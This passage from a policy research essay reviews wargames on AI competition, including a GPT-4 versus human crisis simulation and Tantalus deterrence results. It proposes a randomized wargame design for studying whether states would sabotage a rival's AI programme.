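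Players in an exercise can't lose a relative, an election or a war, which could make them bolder. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a different AI strategy game in which governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader. The game's developers also found that disruption to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable. The first finding may reflect how easy it is to order an imaginary strike, and the second depends partly on what the designers assumed about chips. An audience could make players more cautious. CSIS sent reporters out of the room before play so that lawmakers could speak candidly.

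### A better design

Most of these exercises lack a comparison group, but the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) shows one way to include one. A group of people and OpenAI's GPT-4 each managed the same crisis with the same information, while human players acting as China responded to each separately. But with only one human group and one model, any difference could have been due to chance, and GPT-4 is now far out of date.

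*Tantalus*, a game about deterrence, has a stronger design. Players choose an action, hear any threats from the other players, and can change their minds before acting. Researchers can therefore see attacks that players planned and then abandoned, which are almost impossible to observe in real life. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports results from 394 games and 1,090 players.

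Threats of cyberattack changed fewer plans than nuclear threats did, which is slight evidence against relying on cyber sabotage to deter a rival's AI programme. But when threatened, players were about as likely to abandon a planned cyber operation as a conventional attack, so a state might be able to deter sabotage of its own laboratories. Players made such threats much less often against cyber operations, apparently because they considered these operations inevitable. Players chose when to make threats, so the situations they chose may explain some of these differences. Booth and Reddie also acknowledge that real policymakers may behave differently.

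Researchers could use a similar design to study sabotage directly. They could start with a scenario in which China leads in AI, as in Cyber Surprise, and randomly assign groups to different versions of the briefing.

| Detail to vary | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Intelligence about the Chinese model is 60 or 95 per cent certain | How much proof players want before acting |
| Sabotage would delay China by two weeks or by six months | Whether players still want it when the gain is small |
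| The players' own training run has failed, with or without signs of an intruder | Whether they mistake an accident for an attack |
| Inspection or a private warning is available, or is not | Whether they choose sabotage only for lack of alternatives |
| Players are American, Chinese or from an allied country | Whether the results apply outside Washington |

Players should also write down their own recommendations before and after the discussion, so that researchers can separate individual opinions from the influence of the loudest player. Some groups should face a false alarm. If every suspicious sign turns out to be a real threat, players learn that acting early is wise and never have to explain why they attacked a harmless project.

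Testing whether a briefing changes what groups recommend would take more runs than any one scenario described here has had. Suppose 30 per cent of groups recommended sabotage under one briefing and 60 per cent under another. Researchers would need about 42 groups for each briefing to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 13 players in each group, the 84 groups would need almost 1,100 people, about as many as played *Tantalus*. RAND has run hundreds of games, so 84 is feasible if an organisation is willing to repeat one scenario instead of writing new ones.
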